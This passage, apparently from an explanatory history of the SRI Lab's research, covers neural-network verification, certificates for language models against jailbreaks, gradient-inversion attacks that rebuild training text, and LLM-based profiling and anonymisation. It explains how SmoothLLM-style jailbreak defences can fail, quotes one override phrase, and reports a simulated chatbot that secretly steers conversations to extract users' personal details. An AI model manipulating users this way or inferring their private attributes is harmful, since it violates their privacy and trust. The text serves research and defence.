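The loss of accuracy is much smaller on simple images. For MNIST digits at a radius of 0.1, TAPS reached a certified accuracy of 98.5%, one percentage point below the natural accuracy of ordinary training. The loss is much larger on more varied images. De Palma reports 28.6% natural and 14.1% certified accuracy at a radius of 1/255 on a version of ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. An adversarially trained network of the same design classified 40.3% of the images correctly.

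The "≈0" entries for adversarial training are less certain than the rest, because they mean only that the verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. De Palma certified 17.4% of the first 500 TinyImageNet images for a similar network, so adversarial training alone can make a fair number of images certifiable at the smallest radius.

Other figures in the table are probably too high. Kaulen and colleagues found that researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test images. They did the same in their main results to keep them comparable. When they tuned on separate images for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, every method's results got worse. They concluded that earlier evaluations had substantially overstated how well certified training works on new images.

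Fairer comparisons also shrank the advantage of the newer methods. In published results on MNIST with perturbations of up to 0.3, interval training left 8.2% more images uncertified than the best method did. When Mao and colleagues trained both with the same care, the difference fell to 2.5%. They also found that the methods tend to fail on the same images. Of 10,000 test digits, 452 could not be certified by any of six methods, whereas independent failures would have left almost none. Some images seem to be hard to certify however the network is trained, which limits what another variation on the same idea can achieve.

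Certified accuracy at 8/255 has barely risen since 2021, when the published figure for interval training was 34.97%. SABR reached 35.13% in 2023, and the best 2026 result in the table is 35.84%. Kaulen and colleagues describe progress at larger radii as stalled. Technical limits may have pushed the lab towards other subjects, but the timing alone doesn't show this unless someone involved gives it as a reason. The plateau also didn't extend to the smaller radius of 2/255, where the published figures rose from 62.8% certified and 79.2% natural accuracy for SABR in 2023 to 66.0% and 83.5% in 2026.

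### The price in computing time

Verification has become a bottleneck. Ladner and colleagues report running 60,000 checks on six networks with α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier from outside the lab, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per check. It ran out of time on 2,994 checks, leaving them undecided after a total of more than 830 hours.

The undecided cases also make the accuracy figures uncertain. For the network with 66.0% certified accuracy, 6.6% of the checks timed out, so the true share of robust images could be as high as 72.6%. A wider version of that network classified more unaltered images correctly (85.4%), but its certified accuracy was only 60.3%, with 14.3% undecided. The wider network may be the more robust of the two, but finding out would require a faster verifier.

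Much of this time adds very little. In Kaulen and colleagues' experiments, checking the best MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Reducing the limit to 100 seconds cut the total to 208 hours and did not change how the networks compared. Kaulen and colleagues recommend that researchers aim for networks that take little computation to verify, and warn that the computation needed for fair experiments could restrict the field to groups with large computing facilities.

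### What the theorems rule out

Without splitting, methods that enclose each neuron separately in a convex shape cannot avoid some imprecision, as the toy network shows. A convex shape contains the straight line between any two of its points, so any convex shape around the graph of ReLU from −2 to 2 must include the line z/2 + 1, which joins the two ends. No such method can therefore get the bound on y below 3. A relaxation that encloses both neurons together can reach the exact value of 2.

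The lab proved more general limits of this kind. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, showed that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true specification about those points that intervals cannot prove. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, the lab's ICLR 2024 paper, extended the question to tighter relaxations that treat neurons one at a time. For functions of a single input, these relaxations can exactly analyse a larger class than intervals can. With several inputs, even the tightest of them cannot exactly analyse any ReLU network that computes a function as simple as the larger of two numbers.

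The lab later showed that a many-neuron relaxation cannot analyse some networks exactly, however many neurons it encloses together within a layer. The two ways around this limit are to add specially designed neurons that leave the network's function unchanged, and to divide the input set into pieces.

These theorems show that no single convex relaxation gives exact bounds for every network without splitting. Verification by branch and bound remains possible because it can always split further, though this takes more time. A certificate also doesn't need exact bounds. In the toy example, an upper bound of 3 was enough to prove y ≤ 3.5, although the true maximum is 2.

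They also leave open how accurate a provable network can be. An earlier theorem from the lab is encouraging. As Jovanović and colleagues summarise it, networks that intervals can certify can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. This is consistent with the result about three points, because the theorem allows the network to be chosen to suit the function and tolerance, whereas in the three-point result the network is fixed before the specification that defeats intervals is chosen. But the theorem does not show that training will find a suitable network, and the accuracy figures suggest that current methods fall far short.

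The plateau at 8/255 may be due to the ReLU networks themselves. Melis and colleagues report that SortNet, a design without ReLUs that strictly limits how fast its outputs can change, reached 40.4% certified accuracy there, compared with 35.8% for the best ReLU network. De Palma therefore suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at large radii. This is a conjecture based on measurements, and SortNet had an advantage only in that setting. Its certified accuracy was 56.9% at 2/255 and 18.2% on TinyImageNet, lower than that of most ReLU networks in the table.

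## Why the proofs did not carry over to language models

The SRI Lab tried its methods on transformers before it turned most of its work to language models. *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepT, which could prove that slight changes to the words of a review would not change how a small transformer classified it. Verifiers published in 2026 still work on transformers with only a few layers.

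### Why attention is hard to bound

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding, and passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every token draw on the others. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from each embedding, and all three are again lists of numbers. To find out how much one token should draw on another, it multiplies the first token's query with the second token's key, number by number, and adds up the products. The sum is a score. Softmax then turns a token's scores into weights that add up to 1:

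weight of token j = e^(score j) / (e^(score 1) + … + e^(score n))

The layer uses these weights to average the values.

In the ReLU networks of the previous section, a verifier only has to multiply uncertain quantities by fixed weights. Attention multiplies queries by keys, and both depend on the input, so both factors are uncertain. According to *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), bounding such a product with flat planes leaves an average gap between plane and product of at least the half-width of one factor's range times the half-width of the other's. Doubling both ranges therefore quadruples the minimum gap, whereas doubling the range for a ReLU only doubles its gap.

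Zonotopes help because they record which quantities depend on the same unknown. Suppose x = 2 + e and y = 3 − e, where e can be anything from −1 to 1. With intervals, x lies between 1 and 3 and y between 2 and 4, so the product could be anything from 2 to 12. Multiplying out gives 6 + e − e². A zonotope can't include squared terms, so the verifier replaces e² with a new unknown between 0 and 1, which gives a range of 4 to 7 for the product. The true range is 4 to 6.25. Each product can add a new unknown, and DeepT merges unknowns to keep the computation manageable.

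Softmax is harder still, because each weight depends on every score. Take two tokens whose scores can each lie between −1 and 1. Each exponential is between 0.37 and 2.72, and their sum is between 0.74 and 5.44. Dividing one interval by the other gives a weight between 0.07 and 3.7, although no weight can exceed 1. The true range is 0.12 to 0.88. This error comes from treating the numerator and denominator as unrelated. Verifiers that use sloping lines lose less precision, but *GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) identifies the same failure to track dependencies as the main weakness of DeepT and its predecessor.

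DeepT introduced the multi-norm zonotope and rules for passing it through products and softmax. In a classical zonotope each unknown varies independently, which suits pixels. For embeddings, researchers often measure a change by straight-line distance, so the permitted set is a ball. If an embedding has 256 numbers, the corners of the smallest box around that ball are 16 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface is, so a verifier that starts from the box has to cover many inputs outside the ball. A multi-norm zonotope can limit the unknowns jointly and so represent the ball itself.

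### What DeepT and its successors certified

Bonaert and colleagues tested DeepT on classifiers that label film and business reviews as positive or negative. When an embedding could move by up to a given distance, DeepT proved robustness at radii on average 28 times larger than those of the best earlier verifier. When every word could be replaced by any of its synonyms, DeepT certified long texts for the first time and was 100 to 1,000 times faster than checking the combinations one by one. The lab's code release, eth-sri's *DeepT*, includes an example with six layers. Reproducing all the experiments requires a graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

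Later papers disagree about how DeepT compares with earlier work. Zhang and colleagues write that it is more precise than CROWN-BaF but slower, while Huang and colleagues write that it is faster than the earlier approach but no more precise. Both may be right, because *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared a slow, precise way of computing bounds with CROWN-BaF, a faster hybrid. DeepT probably falls between the two in speed and precision.

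The table shows later verifiers' results on similar networks, all for Yelp reviews. The radii are Huang and colleagues' averages for moving one word's embedding, measured in straight-line distance. The times come from *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), which used somewhat wider networks and a different measure of distance. "Fixed" bounds follow Shi and colleagues. "Optimised" bounds are adjusted separately for each proof.

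| Layers | Radius, fixed | Radius, optimised | Seconds per task, fixed | Seconds per task, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.307 | 0.323 | 0.08 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.211 | 0.221 | 0.17 | 13 |
| 3 | 0.130 | 0.142 | 0.92 | 78 |
| 6 | – | – | 8.05 | 673 |

In 2020, Shi and colleagues verified models with up to three layers and judged BERT, a 2018 language model, too challenging to verify tightly. Huang and colleagues also stopped at three layers in 2026, citing the limits of current techniques and of their hardware. Liu and colleagues went up to six layers, and also verified the four-layer TinyBERT, a compact relative of BERT. The method was therefore not close to working on chatbots when the lab moved on, although this doesn't establish why its researchers did so.

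### Obstacles that more computation could ease

Size is the most obvious obstacle. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) puts the transformers that DeepT certified at about a million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025 as an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), has about a trillion. It uses about 32 billion of them for each token, still about 32,000 times as many as DeepT's networks had.

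Even so, running time may not be the biggest obstacle. In the table, doubling the layers from three to six multiplies the time by about nine. If each further doubling did the same, a 96-layer network would need about 13 hours per task with fixed bounds and six weeks with optimised ones. This is a crude extrapolation from two points, and it leaves out width, which would add a great deal of time. But a large company could pay for a few such runs if they produced a proof.

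The proofs probably would not carry over to language models, because errors in the bounds accumulate with depth. Each layer starts from the loose bounds of the layer before, and from the second layer on, a change to one word affects every position in the text. The certified radius for Yelp more than halves between one layer and three. Some of that drop may be a real loss of robustness, but at greater depth, part of the loss comes from loose bounds. On six-layer networks, Liu and colleagues' optimised bounds certified radii up to 3.6 times larger than the fixed bounds did. Both methods are sound, so those networks were robust at the larger radii even though the fixed bounds could not prove it.

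Better bounds for softmax alone will not solve this. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives a fast way to compute the best possible bound when a verifier has only a separate range for each score. In an artificial test, the method certified 18% of cases with 4 tokens, 0.7% with 16, and none with 32 or more. The longer cases were closer to failing, since the strongest attack left the right answer an average lead of 0.25 at 4 tokens and only 0.01 at 128. But the proved lower bound at 128 tokens was −0.53, so most of the shortfall was either imprecision or damage that the attack missed. To do better, a verifier has to track how the scores depend on one another or split the inputs into cases, as branch and bound does. More computation helps in principle, but may never be enough for a large model.

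Certified training, the other remedy, has worked for text on a small scale. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied it to shallow convolutional networks that classify short texts. Using it for a chatbot would require training the whole model this way, and the method greatly reduces accuracy even on small photographs.

Step-by-step generation also makes verification harder. The verifiers in the table handle networks that read a text once and return a label, whereas a chatbot reads its own output before writing each new token. Suppose the bounds can only narrow each next token to two candidates. The verifier then has to follow both, and after 100 tokens there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible answers. Tighter bounds would rule out many of these possibilities, and a one-word answer has no branches, so computation helps with short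 outputs. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) studied a single-layer version of the decoder-only design on which many advanced language models are based.

### Obstacles that it could not

Every point near an image is also an image, but most points near a word's embedding don't correspond to any word. Casadio and colleagues call this the embedding gap. Because of it, a verifier can spend hours on a ball that contains hardly any sentences a person could type. Shrinking the ball makes the proof easier but leaves even fewer sentences in it. The ball may also contain sentences with a different meaning. In one of their examples, the set is meant to hold variations on "are you a human?", but a language model rephrases this as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is a different question. If the embedding puts both questions in the same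 set, the certificate guarantees that the network will wrongly treat them as the same.

Researchers can reduce the problem by drawing the shape around the embeddings of real sentences, as Casadio and colleagues do, or by specifying a list of synonyms, as DeepT does. In both cases, researchers have to decide what to prove, however fast their computers are.

One advantage of discrete inputs is that, when there are few enough, a program can check them all. Suppose each word in a 100-word text has 10 synonyms and an attacker can change up to three words. There are 161,700 ways to choose three words and 1,000 ways to replace them, and adding the texts with fewer changes gives about 162 million. A small classifier that needs a millisecond per text could check them all in 45 hours, without any abstract interpretation. In the 2019 work on symbol substitutions, enumeration also found adversarial examples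 that a standard attack had missed. But if all 100 words could change at once, there would be about 10¹⁰⁴ texts.

An attacker who can add 20 tokens of their choice from a vocabulary of 50,000 can produce 50,000²⁰ texts, or about 10⁹⁴. A machine that checked a billion billion of them per second would need about 10⁷⁶ seconds, so only a proof that handles many texts at once could cover them all.

A certificate over the 162 million texts would mean that nobody can flip the review's label by swapping up to three words for listed synonyms. It would not cover a rephrased sentence, an added one, or another review. A certificate over the 10⁹⁴ texts would be far more valuable to someone whose agent reads email, because it could mean that no stranger can make the agent leak a bank statement by adding 20 tokens to one particular message. But an attacker can add more than 20 tokens, which is only about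 15 words, and each new message would need its own proof.

The usual specification, that the answer stays the same, also fails for the larger set of permitted changes. It makes sense for pictures because whoever picks epsilon has judged that no permitted change turns a 7 into something else. But twenty free tokens are enough to write "ignore the question above and reply in French", and if the user wrote that, the answer should change. The specification therefore has to describe acceptable outputs directly.

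Some properties of an output are easy to define precisely, such as whether a date is in a valid format, but "harmless" has no such definition. The same sentence about mixing two cleaning products can be a warning in one answer and an instruction in another. Defining "true" would require a way to check any claim about the world. Engineers can use a second model to judge the output, but then the certificate proves only that the second model would classify the output as acceptable.

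Even a narrow rule is hard to specify precisely. Proposed laws would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, so Casadio and colleagues worked with a dataset of 6,800 queries related to "Are you a robot?". The dataset's creators had marked 680 of the queries as ambiguous. Casadio and colleagues sensibly treated these as requiring disclosure, on the principle of "better be safe than sorry", but no verifier could have made that choice for them.

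### Smoothing over words

Randomized smoothing certifies the most common answer over many noisy copies of an input. It avoids the problem of size because it uses only the network's outputs. In Casadio and colleagues' survey, smoothing worked on transformers with up to about a billion parameters, a thousand times as many as DeepT's, and typically used 5,000 to 30,000 runs per certified text.

Pixel noise has no direct equivalent for tokens, as *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out. Methods for text vary the words instead. One option is to hide words at random. Suppose a classifier sees only 10 randomly chosen words of a 100-word text each time, and an attacker has changed three words. The chance that all three stay hidden is

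(90 × 89 × 88) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 0.73,

so the attacker can influence at most 27% of the votes. If one of two labels wins more than 77% of the votes on the original text, it must keep its majority whatever the three new words are. This certificate covers far more than synonyms, but it applies to the voting system and not to the original model, and a classifier that sees a tenth of a text will often be wrong.

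*CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to large language models to certify them against synonym substitution. It filters the input to keep the core meaning, then computes the certified radius on the filtered text. Its introductory example is a sentiment label that flips when someone replaces one word. Labeling sentiment is still classification, the task DeepT started with, though the model is much larger.

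SmoothLLM applies a similar idea to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. It alters random characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the responses. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this assumption rarely holds. In tests with two well-known attacks, the success rate fell gradually as more characters changed. The paper replaces the assumption with a weaker one, that the attack fails with at least a stated probability.

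The guarantee depends on the probability that an attack survives the alterations. If it survives 20% of the time, it succeeds on a majority of 11 independently altered copies in about 1.2% of cases. If it survives 60% of the time, that figure rises to about 75%. Researchers can measure the survival rate for attacks they have, but a new attack may survive more often, and the certificate would not reflect this.

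### Statistical certificates

Gagandeep Singh, first author of the DeepPoly paper, now leads a group at the University of Illinois that certifies language models by sampling. The group's *Lumos* (2025) gives an example of a "probabilistic specification" in which the probability that a model responds safely to a prompt from a stated distribution of "harm-eliciting" prompts must be at least 0.99. A tester draws prompts independently from that distribution, counts the safe responses, and uses the Clopper-Pearson method, a standard way to turn the count into a range for the true rate.

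If all 368 of 368 responses are safe, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the probability of a safe response is at least 0.99. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million would take about 3.7 million prompts without a failure. A larger model takes more compute to run but does not require more prompts, and the tester needs no access to its weights.

Such a certificate is close to a benchmark result, but it also specifies the distribution, so anyone can draw new prompts from it, and includes the uncertainty of the result. The earlier proofs covered every input in a set, whereas this guarantee covers only most inputs drawn from the distribution, so it offers little protection against an attacker who chooses the input.

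Sampling also works poorly when failures are rare. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt once in 10,000 tries. A tester who samples 1,000 answers will see no harmful ones about 90% of the time, and can then say only that the rate is between zero and a fraction of a percent. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this by steering generation towards harmful answers while still giving a rigorous lower bound on their probability.

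*BEAVER* (2025), also from Singh's group, restores some of the certainty of the older proofs. A language model assigns an exact probability to every possible answer, so a verifier can add up the probabilities of the answers it has examined. If the answers that break a rule total 12% and those that obey it total 70%, the true rate of violations is between 12% and 30%, because any share of the unexamined 18% could break the rule. These bounds are deterministic for a single prompt, and BEAVER uses statistics only when it samples prompts to make a claim about a whole distribution of them.

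In one experiment with 300 sampled prompts, BEAVER tested whether adversarial contexts put private information at risk. For each of five models, it showed with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the contexts in the distribution were risky. It counted undecided prompts as not risky, so the true share may be higher. This lower bound shows that the models fail often, but showing that a model is safe would require an upper bound on the share of risky contexts.

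Researchers have also proved guarantees about judges. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) bounds how often a judge will be wrong about new prompts and responses, based on its errors in a sample and how compactly it can be described. The bound holds with a chosen probability, and only while the model's weights, its decoding procedure, its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the distribution of prompts stay the same. The distribution may include adversarial prompts, but if attackers change their methods after certification, the bound has to be recomputed from a new sample.

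## Privacy attacks on training updates and on written text

The SRI Lab's first attack on a language model was LAMP, released the year after DeepT. The obstacles that prevent a proof matter much less to an attacker, who needs only one method that works on real text. Success is also easier to define for privacy than for harmlessness, because researchers can compare the recovered text with the original.

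LAMP's target was federated learning, a way to train a shared model on data that stays with its owners. A phone company can use it to improve next-word prediction without collecting anyone's messages. A central server sends the current model to all participants. Each participant runs it on private data, calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and sends back only those numbers, called the gradient. The server then updates the model:

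new weights = old weights − step size × average gradient

The text never leaves the phone, but the gradient depends on it. Take a neuron that multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results. If the inputs are 3 and 1, and the loss rises by 0.2 for each unit of the neuron's output, the gradient is 0.6 for the first weight and 0.2 for the second. Anyone who sees these gradients can tell that the first input was three times the second. In a language model the inputs are token embeddings, and the server has every token's embedding because the embeddings are part of the model. If the text were a single token, the server could look for the embedding that matches. The gradient for a sentence mixes the contributions of all its tokens, so the attacker has to separate them.

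### Rebuilding a sentence from its gradient

*LAMP* (Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2022) assumes an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the training procedure but tries to learn what it can from the updates. The server has the model's weights and one participant's gradient. The attack also assumes that the server knows the sentence's label and length, since it could otherwise try all the possibilities.

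LAMP starts from random embeddings x, computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts them step by step to minimise

distance(gradient from x, gradient received) + length penalty.

The penalty keeps the embeddings about as long as those of real tokens. At the end, the attack replaces each embedding with the nearest token.

This search often finds the right words in the wrong order, because "nice weather is" can match the gradient about as well as "weather is nice". LAMP therefore pauses the search at intervals to try 200 rearrangements, made by swapping or moving words. It scores each one by how well its gradient matches and how probable the text is according to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The natural order scores better because GPT-2 gives it a higher probability.

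Balunović and colleagues tested LAMP on BERT with 100 sentences from each of three collections. For sentences of five to nine words, LAMP scored 89.6 out of 100 for recovering single words and 51.9 for recovering pairs of neighbouring words. The best earlier attack, TAG, scored 78.9 and 10.2, so most of the improvement was in word order. Without GPT-2, LAMP scored 86.7 for single words but only 26.6 for pairs.

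Longer texts were harder to reconstruct, and the scores on film reviews of 14 to 27 words were 64.7 and 16.3. One review praised "a well-made and often lovely depiction of the mysteries of friendship", which LAMP rebuilt as "a well often made - and lovely depiction mysteries of mysteries of friendship". Most of the original meaning is still clear from the rebuilt text.

Participants can defend themselves by adding random noise to their gradients, but in tests the noise damaged the model more than it protected the text. At the highest noise level, the trained model's score on its own task fell from 0.557 to 0.364, while one variant of LAMP still scored 69.6 for recovering single words.

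### From approximate to exact recovery

LAMP worked much less well when one update covered several sentences. The follow-up attack, *DAGER* (2024), removed most of this weakness for models that generate text. The table gives both attacks' single-word scores against GPT-2 on the short sentences from the LAMP tests.

| Sentences per update | LAMP | DAGER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.3 | 100 |
| 2 | 26.8 | 100 |
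| 4 | 13.4 | 100 |
| 8 | 8.9 | 100 |

DAGER tests each token in the vocabulary separately instead of adjusting embeddings until their gradient fits. The gradient of the weights that produce attention queries is a matrix whose columns are each a weighted sum of the embeddings in the participant's text. Suppose embeddings had only three numbers and the text had two tokens, with embeddings (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). Every column would then lie on the plane where the third number equals twice the first plus the second. A token with the embedding (2, 1, 1) is not on that plane, so it cannot have been in the text.

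A wrong token such as (1, 1, 3) could pass by coincidence. DAGER's theorems show that this is very unlikely when embeddings are long. If the text has fewer tokens than an embedding has numbers, and another matrix in the calculation has full rank, the columns span the same space as the text's embeddings. A random embedding then has probability zero of lying in that space. Computers round numbers, so DAGER accepts any token whose embedding is close enough to the space.

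In one example with 32 sentences and 391 tokens, this test reduced about 50,000 candidates for the first word to fewer than 300. A second test, on the next layer's gradient, left exactly the 32 correct ones. DAGER then extends each sentence one token at a time and checks every extension the same way. This works because models such as GPT-2 process each token using only the tokens before it.

DAGER is limited mainly by the length of the model's embeddings, which is 768 numbers for GPT-2. It scored 98.0 for single words with 32 film reviews per update, but only 2.8 with 64, which usually contain more than 768 tokens in total. It recovered almost everything from Llama 2, a larger model whose embeddings have 4,096 numbers, even with 128 reviews per update (99.7). Larger models can therefore be more exposed to this attack. BERT was harder to attack because it processes each token using the whole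 sentence, and DAGER scored only 37.1 with eight reviews.

Later researchers have found other limits. *SOMP* (2026) describes DAGER as computationally demanding and unstable when an update contains many tokens. *TIGER* (2026) still uses LAMP and DAGER as strong baselines, but leaves DAGER out of its tests on one newer encoder, where a direct adaptation would recover the tokens without their positions.

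### A prize for breaking privacy systems

The lab also used this experience to attack systems that other teams had built. The US PETs Prize Challenge was a government competition for privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs). Entries in one track detected fraudulent payments across banks, and entries in the other predicted who would catch an infectious disease, both without pooling private data. Red teams then attacked the entries. The White House (2023) and NIST both list the lab's team first among the red teams, and the prize was 60,000 US dollars.

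In *The Role of Red Teaming in PETs* (2023), Dekoninck and Dimitrov write that the team "managed to significantly compromise all the systems we evaluated". A non-disclosure agreement kept them from giving details, so outsiders cannot check the claim for each system. "Compromise" seems to cover more than stolen data. In some reports, the team found an entry relatively secure but hardly better than a random model at its task, or showed that a simpler design would balance privacy and usefulness better. Many entries had flaws because their designers had misunderstood the requirements or how the parties would interact.

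### Guessing personal details from ordinary posts

LAMP and DAGER need access to a training process, but *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023; published at ICLR 2024) studied an attacker who needs only public posts and a chatbot. Earlier privacy research on language models had mostly examined whether they repeat their training data. Staab and colleagues tested whether a model could infer someone's age, location or income from text it had never seen. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn" at a nasty intersection. GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre.

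The researchers collected 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They chose comments from 381 forums where people were likely to share personal details, such as forums about particular cities. For each profile they looked for eight attributes: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status.

To protect the Reddit users, the researchers did all the labelling themselves. They rated each label from 1 to 5 for certainty and for difficulty, and could use a search engine for the hardest cases. They also had the forum names, which the models were not given. The main test used the 1,066 labels with a certainty of at least 3. A second person relabelled about a quarter of the data. Where both labellers were at least fairly certain, they agreed on 222 of 246 labels.

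Nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, then received each person's comments and made three guesses per attribute. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was correct 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was correct 95.2% of the time. Its first guess was correct 97.8% of the time for sex, 86.2% for location, 78.3% for age (usually meaning within five years) and 62.5% for income. The smallest Llama 2 model reached 51% overall and the largest 66%.

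These percentages measure agreement with the labellers, who did not know the Reddit users and could be wrong about them. The 1,066 labels cover only about a quarter of the 4,160 combinations of profile and attribute. The study therefore shows that GPT-4 could usually find what a careful human reader had found, not that it could profile 85% of Reddit users. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the results, because models given the beginnings of 720 long comments could complete only a few widely copied items, such as web addresses and well-known jokes. The researchers could not run this check on the Claude models.

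GPT-4 differed from the human labellers more in speed and price than in skill. Two people spent a total of 112 hours on the labelling, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20, or four cents per profile. Staab and colleagues report that it was about 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper. The speed figure compares one person with GPT-4 handling eight requests in parallel. GPT-4 would have been about 30 times faster than a person if it had handled one request at a time, but an attacker has no reason to limit it that way.

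A second experiment simulated a chatbot that secretly steers a conversation towards personal details. Language models also played the users, with invented profiles and instructions not to reveal them. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guesses about location, age and sex were right 59.2% of the time. Real people might be more or less careful than the simulated ones.

### From personal details to names

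GPT-4's scores are now out of date, and newer studies measure a more serious threat. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent with web search could identify the person behind a profile. They took the profiles of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, and removed the identifying details. The agent named 226 users correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The 67% success rate probably does not apply to the average anonymous account because, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, people who link to their real names are easier to find than those who hide them.

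In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested more recent models on 822 invented interviews based on public facts about real people. The best five of 15 configurations named 47% to 48% of the interviewees. Three open-weight models could name 15% to 28% from their training alone, without web search. All the people had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit, so these figures are not estimates for the general population.

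Staab and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate at this, both within and across model families. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) confirms the trend only within families, and reports that one model with 12 billion parameters did better than a 14-billion-parameter model from another family.

### Anonymising text with a second model

Staab and colleagues also tested a standard defence, a Microsoft Azure tool that masks names, places, dates and similar items. GPT-4 still got 55% of the locations right after masking. The tool helped most with facts people had stated directly and least with facts a reader had to infer.

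The lab's alternative, which Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) describe in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, uses two language models, or one model in two roles. The first tries to infer personal details from a text and explains its reasoning. The second receives those inferences and rewrites the passages that gave the details away. The first then attacks the new version:

next text = rewrite(text, inferences from text)

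The loop ends when the first model can infer nothing more, or after a fixed number of rounds. Suppose someone writes that they were 9 when the first iPhone came out and are 25 now. Deleting the 25 still leaves their age easy to infer, because the iPhone came out in 2007. If the first rewrite leaves the iPhone clue in, the next attack can find it.

On 426 of the Reddit profiles, GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of the details from the original text and 66.3% after Azure's masking. When GPT-4 was both attacker and rewriter in the loop, the share fell to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. Repeated rewriting without the attacker's feedback was about ten percentage points worse after five rounds.

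The table shows the gains and losses from the first three rounds. The first two columns give the share of Reddit locations that GPT-4 still guessed correctly, grouped by how precise the label was. The last two give 0-to-1 ratings from a study in which 50 people read synthetic texts rather than the Reddit ones.

| Method | City guessed | Country guessed | Readability | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
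| Azure | 24.6% | 59.2% | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Loop, 1 round | 6.8% | 61.8% | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Loop, 2 rounds | 4.1% | 46.1% | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Loop, 3 rounds | 1.3% | 46.1% | 0.90 | 0.67 |

The text stayed readable, but each round removed some of its meaning. The loop hid cities well but countries badly. Some details may be impossible to hide without changing what the text is about. In one example from Staab and colleagues, the loop removed every direct mention of a writer's sex, but the model still guessed it from a discussion of lipstick.

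GPT-4 was also the final attacker in these tests, which could overstate the protection because the loop removes the clues GPT-4 notices. Staab and colleagues checked other attackers and considered the results representative, but none of those attackers could search the web. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) tested the method against agents that could. It used 53 real interviews whose participants an agent had already identified. After masking with Presidio, another Microsoft tool, three search agents could still identify 26 to 40 people each. After the lab's method they identified 10 to 12, and after AURA, Li and colleagues' own method, 0 to 7. The lab's method looks for eight fixed attributes, whereas AURA first searches for any details that could identify each speaker. Li and colleagues think this wider scope accounts for most of AURA's advantage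 in privacy.

A user of either method may also have to send the original text to the company that runs the model. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) calls this a "privacy paradox". Staab and colleagues had suggested running an open model locally, and found that the largest Llama 3.1 model they tested came close to GPT-4. But that model has 70 billion parameters, which makes it too large for most people's computers.

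### What carried over from verification

The attack papers define their threat models as carefully as the verification papers defined their input sets. In LAMP, the server can read training updates but cannot tamper with the model. The attacker in *Beyond Memorization* has a person's posts and an unmodified language model. LAMP is also mathematically related to attacks on image classifiers, because it searches a set of possible inputs for a sentence that fits a gradient. The anonymiser resembles adversarial training, except that it rewrites text instead of retraining weights. The SRI Lab also found weaknesses in text watermarks and in the vetting of compressed or fine-tuned models.

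The lab no longer made claims that covered every attack. DAGER's theorems establish when text leaks, but not when it is safe. The anonymiser has no theorem, and its 41.6% figure could rise with the next model.

Differential privacy guarantees a limit on what any attacker can learn about one person's data, whatever method they use. Balunović and colleagues point out that it usually makes the trained model less accurate, and Li and colleagues point out that it can make rewritten text hard to read. Certified training involves a similar trade-off.

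Staab and colleagues, who wrote *Beyond Memorization* under a grant for certified AI, recommend in their anonymisation paper that future work develop guarantees for text. They say this could be "paradigm-shifting", but that guarantees against arbitrary attackers have proved difficult even for data much simpler than free text.

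## Rules on what a model may write and what an agent may do

The SRI Lab kept guarantees in one part of its work on language models, where ordinary software enforces rules from outside the network. To certify an image classifier, a verifier must account for every output the network could produce for a whole set of inputs. Software that checks a language model only has to examine what the model has just produced, and it can intervene before that output has any effect. The size of the network and the difficulty of bounding attention therefore no longer matter.

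### From a rule to a mask

The lab's first tool of this kind was LMQL (Language Model Query Language), which Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2022) introduced in *Prompting Is Programming*. An LMQL program combines fixed text, gaps for the model to fill, rules on what may fill them, and ordinary Python code. One example program asks the model for two things to pack for a trip, each of which must come from a given list and be at most two words long.

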